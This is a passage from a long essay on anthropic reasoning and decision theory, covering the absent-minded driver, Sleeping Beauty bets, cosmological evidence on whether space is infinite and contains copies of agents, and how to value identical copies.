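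Carlsmith (2022), by contrast, argues in *A Stranger Priority?* that SIA is better than SSA as a theory of what to believe, and that the presumptuous philosopher is "a bullet that we should consider biting". Armstrong's theory doesn't refute this, since it isn't about what to believe. A physicist who asks how large the universe probably is won't learn much from the fact that the philosopher cares about total welfare. But an agent that only has to choose a policy for its copies doesn't need to answer the physicist's question.

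### The absent-minded driver

Agents seem able to coordinate with their copies without being updateless, since two of the agents that updated also paid up to 2/3 for a ticket. The absent-minded driver, whose likely location depends on his own decision, is a harder test.

The driver can't tell his two exits apart. Leaving at the first is worth 0, leaving at the second is worth 4, and driving past both is worth 1. His program runs on the same input at both exits, so he can't plan to leave only at the second. The best he can do is to continue with some probability p at each exit. This is worth

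(1 − p) × 0 + p(1 − p) × 4 + p² × 1 = 4p − 3p²

which is largest at p = 2/3, where it equals 4/3. Always continuing is worth 1 and always leaving is worth nothing. A UDT agent therefore chooses p = 2/3.

Suppose the driver updates on being at an exit. He reaches the first exit on every trip and the second on a fraction p of trips, so under SIA he is at the first with probability 1/(1 + p). If p is 2/3, the probability is 3/5 for the first exit and 2/5 for the second.

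A CDT driver considers changing only what he does now and expects to follow his policy at any other exit. If he is at the first exit and continues, he will leave at the second a third of the time, for an average of 1/3 × 4 + 2/3 × 1 = 2. If he is at the second exit, continuing gets him 1 and leaving gets him 4. He has a 3/5 chance of being at the first exit and a 2/5 chance of being at the second, so continuing is worth 3/5 × 2 + 2/5 × 1 = 1.6 and leaving is worth 3/5 × 0 + 2/5 × 4 = 1.6. Since the two are equal, he can keep choosing between them with the best probabilities.

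If an EDT driver uses SSA, and counts only his own moments at an exit as the class, he gives each kind of trip its ordinary probability. He calculates 4p − 3p² and also chooses 2/3. But if he uses SIA, he gives double weight to trips that reach the second exit, because they contain two moments at which he could be deciding. His calculation becomes

2(4p − 3p²)/(1 + p)

which is largest at p ≈ 0.53. Before setting out he would have valued that policy at only about 1.28. This is the same fault that led to the price of 4/5.

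The CDT driver has a different problem. Suppose leaving at the first exit is worth 3, leaving at the second is worth nothing, and driving past both is worth 5. His best policy is always to continue. But if he expects himself always to leave, he concludes that he is at the first exit, and that if he continued, he would leave at the second and get nothing. So he leaves and gets 3, as he expected. Always continuing and always leaving are both stable under CDT, and CDT doesn't choose between them.

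### Which problems causal decision theory can handle

*Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* investigates how far the driver's success extends. It counts a policy as a solution for CDT if the policy is ratifiable, meaning that an agent who expects to follow it everywhere else has no reason to depart from it at the current decision point. The paper starts with generalised thirding, under which the agent assigns each possible decision point a probability proportional to how often it expects to be there. Piccione and Rubinstein proved in 1997 that every ex ante optimal policy is ratifiable under these beliefs if everything that depends on the agent's policy is an exact copy of the agent.

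Predictors can often take the place of copies. Suppose the predictor in Newcomb's problem is right only 75% of the time. The agent can imagine that the predictor tosses a coin, fills the opaque box at random on heads, and runs a simulation of the agent on tails. The agent could be the real one after heads, the real one after tails, or the simulation, each with probability 1/3. If the agent is real, taking only the opaque box costs $1,000. If the agent is the simulation, the same choice causes the predictor to put $1,000,000 in the box. On average, taking one box is better by about $333,000, so a CDT agent takes one.

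The paper's main example is a variant of the twins' game. Dorothea and her twin Theodora have robbed a bank, and each can cooperate by staying silent or defect by testifying. Theodora faces the choice twice, but a drug stops her from remembering the first time. She counts as cooperating only if she stays silent both times.

| Dorothea | Theodora cooperates both times | Theodora defects at least once |
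|---|---|---|
| Cooperates | 3 | 0 |
| Defects | 5 | 2 |

The figures are Dorothea's utilities. She believes that if she would cooperate with probability p, Theodora cooperates on each occasion with probability 1/6 + 2p² − (4/3)p³. Theodora would behave this way if she ran three simulations of Dorothea each time, then followed the majority with probability 5/6 and went against it with probability 1/6. There would then be six simulations of Dorothea and one real Dorothea, so Dorothea should assign probability 6/7 to being in a simulation.

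Under those beliefs, three policies are ratifiable. Cooperating with probability of about 0.88 is the ex ante optimal policy and is worth about 2.19. Never cooperating is worth about 2.08. Cooperating with probability of about 0.36 is worth about 1.68 and is the worst policy she could follow. Suitable beliefs therefore add the best policy to CDT's solutions without removing the worst one.

How much the paper can prove depends on how smoothly other parts of the world respond to changes in the agent's policy.

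| How others' behaviour depends on the agent's policy | What the paper proves |
|---|---|
| As a function of a fixed number of independent samples of the agent's acts | Every ex ante optimal policy is ratifiable under generalised thirding applied to simulations |
| Differentiably, so that tiny changes in the policy have roughly proportional effects | Every ex ante optimal policy is ratifiable under suitably adjusted beliefs |
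| Continuously, so that there are no sudden jumps | Some ratifiable policies of closer and closer approximations converge on the ex ante optimal ones |
| With sudden jumps | In some cases, no reasonable theory of self-locating belief makes the optimal policy ratifiable |

The agent and everything that depends on it must also be able to randomise independently each time they act, and the paper shows that this condition can't be dropped.

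In the differentiable case, the adjusted beliefs give the agent some probability of being anything whose behaviour depends on its own, whether or not that thing is a literal simulation. The probability rises with how often the thing acts and how strongly it responds to small changes in the agent's policy. Infinitely many choices of these probabilities satisfy the definition, and all of them lead to the same ratifiable policies. They therefore look more like a way of writing the effects of a policy in causal terms than like beliefs about where the agent is. Someone who already thinks that CDT is right may welcome this, because it shows that a causal agent need not give up the gains from coordination. But UDT finds the best policy without these beliefs, by calculating it directly.

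### A defence of agents that update

Some philosophers think EDT agents should go on updating even though this can lead them to pay 4/5 for the ticket. The usual objection is that a clever bookmaker could exploit them. In an example that the philosopher Rachael Briggs devised, Sleeping Beauty receives one offer on Sunday and another each time she wakes. With round figures, the offers are as follows:

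| Coin | Sunday's bet | Bet on each waking | Wakings | Final result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | Wins $17 | Loses $19 | 1 | Loses $2 |
| Tails | Loses $14 | Wins $6 | 2 | Loses $2 |

Sunday's bet is worth $1.50 on average, so she accepts it. When she wakes, she uses SIA to assign tails a probability of 2/3. As an EDT agent that values her total winnings, she also counts $6 twice on tails, so the second bet seems to be worth ⅔ × $12 − ⅓ × $19, or about $1.67. She accepts it too, and the two bets together lose her $2 however the coin lands. Without updating, she would have valued the second bet at ½ × $12 − ½ × $19 = −$3.50 and refused it.

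*In defense of anthropically updating EDT* replies that the bookmaker succeeds only if Beauty can't commit on Sunday to how she will bet. If she can, she has nothing to update on yet, and under EDT she should commit to taking only Sunday's bet. If she can't, she must decide again when she wakes. By then she believes that tails is more likely, and she knows that she will make the same choice at any other waking. On this view, the fact that her earlier self would have preferred another policy doesn't by itself give her a reason to refuse the bet she is then offered. An EDT agent refuses to pay in counterfactual mugging for the same reason.

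A further argument is that beliefs shouldn't depend on values or on a decision rule. Double counting happens only if an agent follows something like EDT and cares about its copies. If the agent became selfish or changed to CDT, the objection to SIA would disappear, although nothing about the coin would have changed. It seems odd to base the probability of tails on how much one cares about other people. The defence also includes independent reasons to update. If someone thinks of "I" as a point of view that could equally have belonged to any observer, how they should update depends on how likely they were to exist. They arrive at SSA with a reference class of all observers if they were bound to exist in any suitable world, and at SIA if a world with more observers gave them more chances to exist.

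Refusing to update doesn't always protect an EDT agent either. In one of the post's examples, ten people sit in separate cubicles while God tosses a coin. God gives a red jacket to one of them at random if it lands heads, and to all ten if it lands tails. Everyone with a red jacket may take a bet. Suppose it pays $5 on heads and costs $1 on tails. Before the toss, each person would expect to lose money, because they have only a 1/20 chance of winning $5 and a 1/2 chance of losing $1. If someone sees their red jacket, doesn't update, and thinks the others' choices are independent of theirs, they value the bet at ½ × $5 − ½ × $1 = $2 and accept. If they do update, they give tails a probability of 10/11 and refuse. Not updating is the right correction only when the copies' decisions are fully linked and the agent cares about all of them.

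This example seems to be a successful objection to the simple advice that EDT agents should never update. It is less effective against UDT. Under UDT, each person chooses what to do with a red jacket before they know whether they will get one. They choose to refuse, and no one has to work out how much updating would make up for a weak link.

The defence has an uncomfortable consequence when an agent can control how many copies it has. Suppose a woman has a lottery ticket with a 1% chance of winning, and resolves that if it wins she will make 999 copies of herself with exactly the memories she has now. If she uses SIA, this resolution raises her probability of a win to about 91%, because a world where the ticket won would contain 1,000 women with her memories instead of one. An EDT agent could therefore treat the resolution as a way to make the ticket more likely to win. The defence's reply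 is that such cases are no worse than other odd results that supporters of EDT have already accepted. That may reassure those supporters, but it gives other people no reason to accept EDT.

Dai made the updateless reply in the comments. He imagined an agent who expects its future self to update in ways it dislikes, but who doesn't want to commit to a particular act, because its future self will think better. Such an agent would want to make itself updateless and remove its indexical values. If most agents could do this, most agents who ever exist would have stopped updating long ago, and it would be strange if almost nobody used the philosophically correct way to reason.

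The post's author answered that those agents have stopped because their predecessors bound them, and that he has no such predecessor. He accepted that an agent should make itself updateless from now on if it can, using the beliefs it has when it makes the change. But he saw no reason to give up what he had already learned, because doing so would serve only a hypothetical earlier self.

Dai doubted that the present moment has this special status. Someone who isn't yet sure about UDT might resolve to use today's prior if they later adopt it. But when they do, they might reflect that they would have made the same resolution at fifteen if they had known about UDT, and that their ignorance was a historical accident they could now correct. They would then have to decide whether to go back to the prior they had at fifteen or to an even earlier one. A fixed decision rule would settle this for a program,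 but Dai pointed out that people don't follow one. They change their minds in response to philosophical arguments, and he didn't know which prior those arguments would eventually favour.

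## Which assumptions about space produce copies, and whether copies could meet

An infinite universe could contain copies of an agent even if nobody made them. The argument has three premises: space is infinite, a finite region can have only finitely many distinguishable histories, and starting conditions vary at random from one region to another. Even if all three are true, the copies may be too far apart ever to affect one another.

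Ellis and Brundrit argued in 1979 that an infinite and roughly uniform universe should contain regions with histories very similar to ours. Garriga and Vilenkin went further in *Many worlds in one* (2001), concluding that infinitely many regions the size of our observable universe have had exactly the same history as ours up to now, though their futures may differ.

If infinitely many regions have only finitely many possible histories, some history must occur infinitely often, but it could be the history of a region where nothing ever happens. Our own history recurs only if other regions have some chance of repeating it. If each has the same chance p, however small, and develops independently, the chance that none of n regions repeats our history is (1 − p)^n, which approaches zero as n grows. Knobe, Olum and Vilenkin therefore conclude in *Philosophical Implications of Inflationary Cosmology*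 that our history occurs in infinitely many regions with probability 1. It is possible in principle for our history to occur only finitely often, but the probability is zero, as it is for a fair coin tossed forever to land heads every time.

### Whether space is infinite

Knobe, Olum and Vilenkin derive infinite space from inflation, a period of extremely fast expansion in the very early universe. In most models, inflation ends at different times in different places, and the part that is still inflating grows faster than it decays. Aguirre and Tegmark (2011), in *Born in an Infinite Universe*, give a simple formula for this. If space expands at a rate H and inflation typically lasts for a time T in any one place, the inflating volume after a time t is the original volume multiplied by

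e^((3H − 1/T)t)

This grows without limit if 3H is larger than 1/T, as it must be for inflation to get going at all.

Whether a region like ours is infinite at a given time depends on how spacetime is divided into moments, and relativity allows many ways to divide it. People in a region where inflation has ended would naturally count time from its end there. Counted this way, the region has had infinite volume ever since, even if another way of counting makes the whole universe finite at any given time, though always growing.

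Coule, in *Avoiding paradox with infinite space*, regards this as a trick, because observers outside the region would think it finite but growing. He also doubts that inflation could turn a finite beginning into an infinite space, since some theorems suggest that it has been going on for only a finite time. But those theorems limit inflation's past, and the infinite volume comes from inflation continuing forever into the future. The possibility that inflation was never eternal therefore seems a stronger objection. Aguirre and Tegmark acknowledge that theorists can construct models in which inflation isn't eternal. They also leave open how to reconcile an infinite space with arguments that a universe whose empty space has a constant positive energy contains only a finite number of independent parts.

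Astronomers can't measure the size of the whole universe, but they can measure how space curves in the part they can see. They express this curvature as a number, Ω_K, which is zero if space is flat, negative if it is "closed" (curved like the surface of a sphere), and positive if it is "open" (curved like a saddle). The main evidence comes from the cosmic microwave background (CMB), radiation left over from the early universe, and from the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI), which maps galaxies and quasars.

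*Reanalyzing DESI DR1* (2025) gives separate results for the CMB and for DESI. *SPT-3G D1* (2025) combines DESI with CMB measurements from the South Pole Telescope (SPT), the Atacama Cosmology Telescope (ACT) and the Planck satellite. *DESI DR2 Results IV* (Adame, Aguilar and colleagues, 2026) adds a more precise measurement of distant hydrogen gas.

| Data | Source | 1,000 × Ω_K |
|---|---|---|
| CMB alone | *Reanalyzing DESI DR1* | −8.7 (+6.2, −5.6) |
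| DESI alone | *Reanalyzing DESI DR1* | 21 ± 40 |
| SPT, ACT and DESI | *SPT-3G D1* | 5.1 ± 1.7 |
| SPT, ACT, Planck and DESI | *SPT-3G D1* | 2.7 ± 1.2 |
| CMB and DESI with the new hydrogen measurement | Adame and colleagues | 2.1 ± 1.1 |

The CMB alone slightly favours closed space, while the combined results favour open space by two or three standard errors. *Cosmological constraints from a joint DESI DR1 Full-Shape and DR2 BAO* (2026) also finds a preference for open space of about 2.4 standard errors, but reports that it falls below two when the Planck data are analysed differently. In *Cosmological constraints from the DESI DR1 Bispectrum Full-Shape and DR2 BAO* (2026), adding information about how galaxies cluster leaves a preference of about two standard errors. *Stress-testing the spatially flat Universe* (2026) mildly favours open space without assuming a particular history of expansion.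 These analyses share much of their data, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent analyses would be.

A confirmed detection of open space would support an infinite universe, because the simplest open space is infinite. But it would also raise questions about inflation, the theory that is supposed to explain an infinite universe. *SPT-3G D1* points out that inflation should have left far too little curvature for current experiments to detect.

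A result very close to zero wouldn't prove that space is infinite either. Suppose Ω_K is −0.0001, which these surveys couldn't distinguish from zero. In its simplest form, space would then be finite, with room for somewhat more than 100,000 regions the size of ours, which is far too few for exact repetition to be likely.

Space can also be flat and still finite. In some video games, a spaceship that leaves the right side of the screen reappears on the left, and one that leaves the top reappears at the bottom. The screen is flat, but the spaceship's world has a finite area and no edge. Copi, Mihaylov and colleagues (2026), in *The Topology of the Universe*, explain that curvature is a local property, while the size of the whole depends on topology, meaning how space connects with itself. Flat space has 18 possible topologies, and only one of them is the familiar infinite space with no loops.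 Some of the others loop round in one or two directions but go on for ever in the rest, so their volume would still be infinite. Open space can be finite too. Bostrom (2002), in *Self-Locating Belief in Big Worlds*, therefore infers an infinite universe from flat or open space only "assuming the simplest topology".

If space loops back on itself on a small enough scale, light from the same place can reach us from several directions and produce matching circles of warm and cool spots in the CMB. Copi and colleagues report that three decades of searches have found no definitive evidence of this, but have ruled out only some topologies, sizes and observer positions. *Limited Impact of CMB B-mode Polarization on Constraints on Cosmic Topology* (2026) adds that a long enough period of inflation would have stretched any loops beyond the observable region, making them hard to detect. In that case,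 the searches would find nothing whether space was infinite or finite but very large.

In a looped space, light from a single object can reach an observer by different routes, producing repeated images that Copi and colleagues call "clones". These aren't copies in the sense that matters for UDT, because there is only one object. An agent that saw its own clone would be seeing itself at an earlier time.

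Schwitzgebel argues that infinite space is still the most straightforward reading of the evidence. If space isn't infinite, it must either close up on itself or have an edge, and an edge would require new laws about what happens to particles that reach it. This is a reasonable appeal to simplicity, but no measurement confirms that space is infinite.

### How many histories a region can have

We can describe a region's history by dividing the region into small cells and recording what each contains at successive moments. Classical physics would allow infinitely many histories, because we could always use smaller cells and describe their contents more precisely. Quantum mechanics limits how finely we can distinguish histories, because two that are too similar can interfere with each other, and then both contribute to a single outcome instead of being alternatives. Knobe and colleagues count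 only histories coarse enough not to interfere, and a finite region has finitely many of those in a finite time.

Suppose a box contains a radioactive atom, which decays by emitting a particle. A history specifies which cells of the box the atom and the particle occupy at each moment. The cells must be larger than the particle's quantum wavelength and the moments far enough apart, so the box has only finitely many histories.

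*Many worlds in one* puts the number of histories for a region as large as ours at no more than about e^(10^244). The exponent, 10^244, is roughly the number of cells in the region and its whole past if each cell is one Planck length across and lasts one Planck time, the scales at which physicists expect current theories to fail. Using atom-sized cells instead lowers the exponent to less than 10^150.

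Soler Gil and Alfonseca (2013), in *About the Infinite Repetition of Histories in Space*, doubt that the number of possible histories is finite. The finite count assumes a limit on the energy in a region, but gravitational energy can be negative, so matter can become arbitrarily dense if gravity compensates, as happens inside black holes. Garriga and Vilenkin set such cases aside as remote from human experience. Soler Gil and Alfonseca reply that every history passed through similar conditions at the big bang, and that the Earth orbits a black hole at the centre of the galaxy.

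The point about the big bang seems answerable. Garriga and Vilenkin start counting at recombination, when the universe had cooled enough for atoms to form, so earlier events matter only through the conditions they left behind. The black hole is a harder case, but nothing that happens inside it can affect an agent on Earth, so the agent's copies need only the same gravitational pull outside the black hole.

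Soler Gil and Alfonseca also suggest that the number of cells may increase as the universe expands, so that histories keep diverging and never repeat. If so, two regions might not stay identical forever, but copies of an agent need to match only up to the present. The number of possible histories up to any given date can be finite even if it grows with time.

Coule objects that life is more varied than a count of quantum states suggests. The observable region has about 10^(10^120) possible states, but he can easily describe a larger number of games using cellular automata, which are grids of cells that change according to simple rules. He concludes that repeated lives may be much further away than the count implies, or may not occur at all. However, each game that someone actually plays leaves a physical record in brains, on paper or in a computer, so the number of different games played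 in the region can't exceed its number of possible histories, and the rest are only games that someone could have played.

UDT doesn't require exact physical repetition. A digital computer returns the same output despite small differences in its voltages or the positions of its atoms, so two machines can run the same program on the same input even if no two regions match atom for atom. The similar histories that Ellis and Brundrit predicted would be enough, even if space were continuous and the number of exact histories infinite.

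### Random beginnings and the nearest copy

Inflation would also make starting conditions vary. It stretched quantum fluctuations into differences in density, which gravity later amplified into galaxies. *Parallel Universes* (Tegmark, 2003) describes the result as ergodic, meaning that the range of conditions across places in one universe matches the range that one place would show across many randomly generated universes. This holds if space is infinite, variations in density shrink towards zero on large scales, and the densities follow the bell-curve statistics that the most popular models of inflation predict.

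Astronomers can check the second of these conditions within the observable region. The mass inside randomly placed spheres with a radius of 3 × 10^23 metres varies by about as much as its average. At 10^25 metres it varies by about 1%, and near the edge of the observable region by about one part in 100,000. Soler Gil and Alfonseca reasonably object that nobody has checked whether this uniformity continues beyond the edge. If all matter lay in one finite island in an infinite void, space could be infinite without containing any copies.

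Soler Gil and Alfonseca's other objections to random repetition are less convincing. They argue that the histories close to ours take up a finite volume in an infinite space of possibilities, so a random history has zero chance of being among them. This assumes that equal volumes are equally likely. A person's height has a positive chance of being between 170 and 171 centimetres, even though the number line is infinite, because heights cluster. Inflation similarly makes some starting conditions much more likely than others. They also argue that chaos drives apart any two histories that start out slightly different. But a distant region needs only some chance of ending up with a matching agent, even if its history doesn't follow ours closely all the way.

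Tegmark's estimates of how far away the nearest repetitions are give some idea of the scale:

| What repeats | Distance in metres |
|---|---|
| A person | 10^(10^29) |
| A sphere with a radius of 100 light years | 10^(10^91) |
| A whole observable region | 10^(10^115) |

He derives the last figure by estimating that about 10^115 protons could fit into a region of that size at a temperature of no more than 10^8 kelvin. Treating each as a slot that is either full or empty gives 2^(10^115) possible arrangements, or roughly 10^(10^115). Finding a match would take a search of about that many regions, and the distance grows as the cube root of the number searched. Taking the cube root divides the exponent, 10^115, by three, and converting from region widths to metres adds about 26 to it. Neither change matters for such a rough figure. Tegmark gave the same distances in *The Multiverse Hierarchy*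 (2009).

The nearest copy of a person is probably closer than the table suggests, because planet formation and evolution make people more likely than they would be if atoms were arranged at random. Two people who are identical now might still see different things a second later. If everything within 100 light years of them is also identical, they will have the same perceptions for the next century.

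A copy of a program may be much closer than Tegmark's estimate for the nearest copy of a person, though still extremely far away. As a rough illustration, suppose an AI's program and memories occupy 10^15 bits, and that machines elsewhere hold that many random bits. The nearest match would be about 10^(10^14) metres away.

### Whether copies could ever meet

Whether copies could ever meet depends on the event horizon. This is the greatest distance from which an event happening now could ever affect us, so unlike the edge of the observable region, it depends on how space will expand in the future. *Viaggiu holographic dark energy in light of DESI DR2* (2026) gives the standard formula. In units where light travels one unit of distance per unit of time, the distance to the horizon at time t is

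R = a(t) × ∫ dt′/a(t′), taken from t to infinity

Here a is the scale of the universe, which doubles when the distances between far-off galaxies double. If expansion keeps accelerating, a eventually becomes so large that later times add almost nothing to the integral, which makes R finite. If the energy of empty space stays constant, the horizon settles at about 17 billion light years, or 1.6 × 10^26 metres.

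That distance in metres has 27 digits, while Tegmark's distance to the nearest copy of a person has about 10^29. Tegmark notes that if the acceleration continues, the space between such regions will always expand too quickly for light to cross it.

The expansion of the universe may not keep accelerating. Physicists attribute the acceleration to dark energy, which they describe by w, the ratio of its pressure to its energy density. If dark energy is a constant energy of empty space, w is always −1. Adame and colleagues find that DESI and CMB data together favour a changing w by 2.7 standard errors, or by 3.2 when they add data on exploding stars. *Breaking Free from the Swampland of Impossible Universes through the DESI Portal* (2026) lists earlier DESI results that range from 2.8 to 4.2 standard errors, depending on which exploding stars astronomers use, and from 3.2 to 3.3 after astronomers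 recalibrate the star data.

*DESI Dark Secrets* (2025) uses a baseline model that fits these data, in which w is about a − 1.7, where a is the scale of the universe relative to today. In this model, w was close to −1.7 in the early universe and is −0.7 now. Dark energy speeds up expansion only while w is below −1/3, and w will pass that point when the universe has grown by another 37%. It then keeps rising, and the dark energy fades. Expansion would stop accelerating and the integral would have no limit, so there would be no event horizon. *Questioning Cosmic Acceleration with DESI* (2025) argues that expansion may already be slowing down and will eventually stop, in a "Big Stall".

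The formula for w was designed to fit past observations, so using it to predict the distant future is risky. *ΛCDM* (2025) points out that if the formula were right, we would be living at a very special time, shortly after dark energy suddenly appeared and then disappeared.

Even without a horizon, copies would wait an extremely long time for each other's light. In a flat universe that contains mostly matter, the distance light can cover, measured on today's scale, grows as the cube root of the time available. Light from Tegmark's nearest copy of a person would therefore take about 10^(3 × 10^29) years to arrive. The nearest copy would be closer in open space, because its volume grows exponentially with distance. A rough calculation with Ω_K = 0.0021 and the same odds of a match puts that copy about 10^57 metres away, which is still more than 10^30 times as far as the horizon would be. Without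 a horizon, the wait would again be on the order of 10^(10^29) years, because light makes slower and slower progress once curvature controls the expansion.

An infinite universe therefore gives an agent good reason to think it has copies, but no reason to think they are within reach. Very short programs may be an exception. Tegmark estimates that our observable region has at least 10^20 habitable planets. If each had ten billion computers running random programs, a chance match would be likely only for programs of about 100 bits or fewer. Designers on different planets might also write the same longer program because they were solving the same problem, but nobody knows how often.

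### How common nearby rivals must be

An agent may still be unable to tell whether a rival copy is nearby, since someone could have installed its program on a second machine. The following calculation is not from the literature, and its payoffs are invented. It adapts the contest over ten units of fuel to a machine that doesn't know whether it has a rival. If the machine shares, it waits for another to arrive before taking its part, and one unit evaporates if none comes.

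| Output | No rival nearby | Rival copy nearby |
|---|---|---|
| Grab | 10 | 1 |
| Share | 9 | 5 |

The machines receive the same input wherever they are, so they all grab or all share. Let p be the fraction of them with a rival nearby. Grabbing gives each machine an average of 10(1 − p) + p = 10 − 9p units, and sharing gives 9(1 − p) + 5p = 9 − 4p. Sharing is better only if p > 1/5. If there are infinitely many machines, "fraction" has to mean something like the proportion in larger and larger spheres, which is how Knobe and colleagues define frequency.

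Accidental copies add almost nothing to p. Given Tegmark's estimate of the distance to a person's nearest copy, the probability that a given agent has an accidental copy within its horizon is less than 1 in 10^(10^29). The agent can have infinitely many copies and still do best to grab, because nearly all of them have no other copy within their horizon.

Designers could easily make p large enough by duplicating the machine. Suppose a fraction f of the projects that build this machine make two and put them on the same site, while the others make one. Each pair contributes two machines, so p = 2f/(1 + f), and sharing is better if f is greater than 1/9. A designer who builds only one machine should then expect it to waste a unit of fuel waiting for a rival, because it follows a policy that does well across all the projects. The designer can avoid this waste by giving the machine reliable evidence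 that it is alone, because its input would then differ from that of the machines with rivals.

The threshold also depends on how much a lone machine loses by waiting. If it loses c units, sharing is better when p is greater than c/(4 + c). Reducing the loss from 1 unit to 0.1 lowers the threshold from 20% to about 2.4%. Designers could therefore make sharing worthwhile even when rivals are rare by reducing how much a machine loses when it checks for them.

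### Copies that need no infinite space

Duplicated software is the most ordinary source of copies, and the most likely to put them in reach of the same resources. A more speculative source is the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, according to which a measurement with several possible outcomes produces all of them, each in its own branch of reality. An agent would then have copies in other branches even if space is finite, and they would remain indistinguishable until they saw different results. Knobe and colleagues note that the reality of these branches is controversial, whereas distant regions belong to the same spacetime as ours. For practical purposes, separate branches can't affect one another, so copies in them can't compete for fuel.

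Branches also show why an agent can't always give its copies equal weight. Suppose an experiment has a 1 in 1,000 chance of giving the result "up", and an agent performs it ten times. There are 1,024 branches, one for each sequence of results, and most of them have about five "ups". An agent that counted every branch equally would expect "up" half the time. Aguirre and Tegmark argue that infinite space removes this difficulty, because agents in infinitely many places would perform the same experiment, and the proportion who saw "up" would be 1 in 1,000.

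Endless time could also produce copies. Schwitzgebel argues that if particles keep moving after the stars have died, they will eventually form a near-duplicate of our galaxy by chance. Small objects are much more likely than large ones to form this way, so lone brains would be more common than duplicate galaxies. Most such brains would have false memories and would probably fall apart before their choices had any effect.

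A computer simulation of an agent is another kind of copy. Coule objects that a computer would need far more states than the universe it simulated. This may rule out a complete simulation of our universe inside a similar one, but simulating one agent and its surroundings would take far fewer states. The people running the simulation could watch the agent, reward it or switch it off, so its choices could matter to them even if it never met another copy.

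In 2010, Dai suggested that a person should make decisions for all their copies, simulated and unsimulated. He added that someone who thought the unsimulated copy's decisions had the most important consequences could act mostly as if that copy were the only one. Fifteen years later, he wrote that he had come to treat influence through his simulated copies as about as important as influence through the unsimulated one. He now thought that some universes probably had vastly more computing power than ours, and that their inhabitants might run simulations for many reasons, including entertainment, altruism and curiosity about aliens. He also thought that human civilisation was handling AI development badly, which made trying to influence the unsimulated world less worthwhile.

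His other reason was that he had been lucky in ways that seemed more likely in a simulation. An updateless agent could make a similar point, although Dai's version sounds like updating on his own experience. If simulations contain a larger share of the copies with such lucky lives, a policy for those copies has more of its effects in simulations. Dai now writes partly for possible simulators, hoping his ideas will interest them even if people here ignore his work. When someone asked how he could know about universes with more computing power, he agreed that they were very hard to reason about and said his view was just his best guess.

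## How to compare policies when there are infinitely many copies

Suppose the walker with the umbrella has N copies on distant planets, all facing the same kind of weather, and no copy can affect another. Taking the umbrella only on overcast mornings is worth 6 to each copy and always taking it is worth 5, so the totals are 6N and 5N. Multiplying both values by the same positive number doesn't change which policy is better. So an agent whose copies can't affect one another, and whose output does equal good in each place, can often do what it would have done if it were alone.

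That reasoning assumes that the copies' results simply add up, that N is the same in every world the agent takes seriously, and that N is finite.

### What a duplicate is worth

In *The Moral Status of Independent Identical Copies*, Dai questioned whether identical copies should count separately. In the thought experiment, Omega tells the listener that all of humanity lives in a simulation, and that 100 identical simulations are running in different parts of the real universe. They don't communicate, but they started from the same deterministic code and data and will stay in step until the universe ends. The organisation that maintains them has almost run out of money. Omega lets the listener choose between shutting down 99 of them to keep one for certain, and taking a gamble with a 1% chance of keeping all 100 and a 99% chance of losing every one.

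The expected number of surviving simulations is one in both cases, so the organisation, which follows a version of utilitarianism, is indifferent. Dai preferred to keep one for certain, and guessed that most people would too. He called the intuition behind this "identical copy immortality". On this view, extra copies add little value, and losing some does little harm as long as one survives.

If n identical simulations are together worth v(n), keeping one is worth v(1) and the gamble is worth v(100)/100. When every copy has full value, both options are worth 1. When value grows as the square root of n, the gamble is worth 0.1, and when duplicates add nothing, it is worth 0.01.

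One person who replied to Dai defended the certain option by arguing that a mind can't notice whether 100 or 200 machines are running it, so doubling the number gives it no extra pleasure. Another said two identical minds are like two copies of a book, which together aren't twice as important as one copy of a different, equally good book. If there were nine identical Bobs and one Alice, and eight people had to die, this commenter would spare Alice and one Bob. A third preferred the certain option because it avoids risk. But people avoid risking money because their first $100 does more for them than their last, so anyone making this defence would have to explain why the first copy should be worth more than the last.

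A dissenter thought it reasonable to be indifferent between the two options, because human intuitions evolved when nobody could copy people. He asked what would change if someone else were running 50 more copies that were sure to survive. With square-root values, keeping one of the original hundred would then be worth √51, or about 7.14, and the gamble about 7.12, so Dai's preference would nearly disappear. The dissenter tested his view with a third option, in which the organisation switches off all its servers and spends the money on having a good time, and he still thought it worse than the other two. Someone who gave duplicates no value would have to call all three equal once the 50 copies were safe.

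Part of the dispute is about whether identical brains produce only one stream of experience, a view Bostrom called "Unification" in a paper. Dai asked whether a partial belief in Unification fully explains the preference for the certain option, or whether two identical streams could also be worth less than twice as much as one. According to a commenter, Bostrom found it implausible that torturing someone would be any less wrong because an exact copy of the resulting brain state existed elsewhere. That seems right about the torturer's victim, but it doesn't settle how much worse it is if there is a second, identical victim.

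The view that duplicates add nothing is harder to defend in an infinite universe. Suppose one policy cures 99% of patients and another cures 1%. If every history with a positive probability occurs somewhere, as Knobe and colleagues argue, then each patient recovers somewhere and dies somewhere under either policy. Counting each distinct life once would make the policies equally good. To prefer the first, an agent has to care how common each kind of life is, which means giving duplicates some weight.

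### When the copies toss separate coins

Copies can also affect how much risk an agent should take. Suppose an agent can have 1 unit of something for certain, or toss a coin for 3 units or nothing, and its utility is the square root of the amount. A lone agent takes the certain unit, which has a utility of 1, because the gamble's expected utility is only ½√3, or about 0.87. Now suppose many copies face this choice, each with its own coin, and their utility is the square root of the average amount they receive. They should all gamble, because about half of them will win, which makes the average close to 1.5 and their utility about 1.22.

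| Number of copies | Value of the certain unit | Value of the gamble |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.87 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.05 |
| 3 | 1 | 1.12 |
| 10 | 1 | 1.21 |
| Very many | 1 | 1.22 |

Two copies are enough to reverse the choice, provided they bet on separate coins. If the copies all bet on whether a physical theory is true, they all win or all lose, and the gamble is worth 0.87 however many copies there are. An agent that judged its policies by this average would be more willing to gamble on local chance events than on facts that all its copies share.

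The result also depends on whether we take the square root before or after averaging. If the units are meals, and a second meal does a hungry person less good than the first, we should take the square root of each copy's own amount and then average. The average utility of gambling is then 0.87 for any number of copies. This calculation seems better for ordinary welfare, because copies in distant regions can't share their winnings and those who lose go hungry. Taking the square root of the average suits an agent whose goal depends only on the overall result.

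### Small chances of enormous worlds

In those examples, the agent knew how many copies it had. Suppose instead that it gives a weight of one in a million to a large world with a billion copies and the rest of its weight to a small world with one. It can return A, which brings 1 unit to each copy in the small world and nothing in the large one, or B, which does the reverse. A is worth just under 1, while B is worth

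10⁻⁶ × 10⁹ = 1,000

B is still better as long as it gives each copy in the large world more than about a thousandth of a unit. The agent is almost certain that the large world isn't real, yet its choice depends almost entirely on the outcomes there. The presumptuous philosopher makes the same bet when he values the total. This isn't a problem if the same output is best in both worlds, but an agent that is unsure about physics can't assume that it is.

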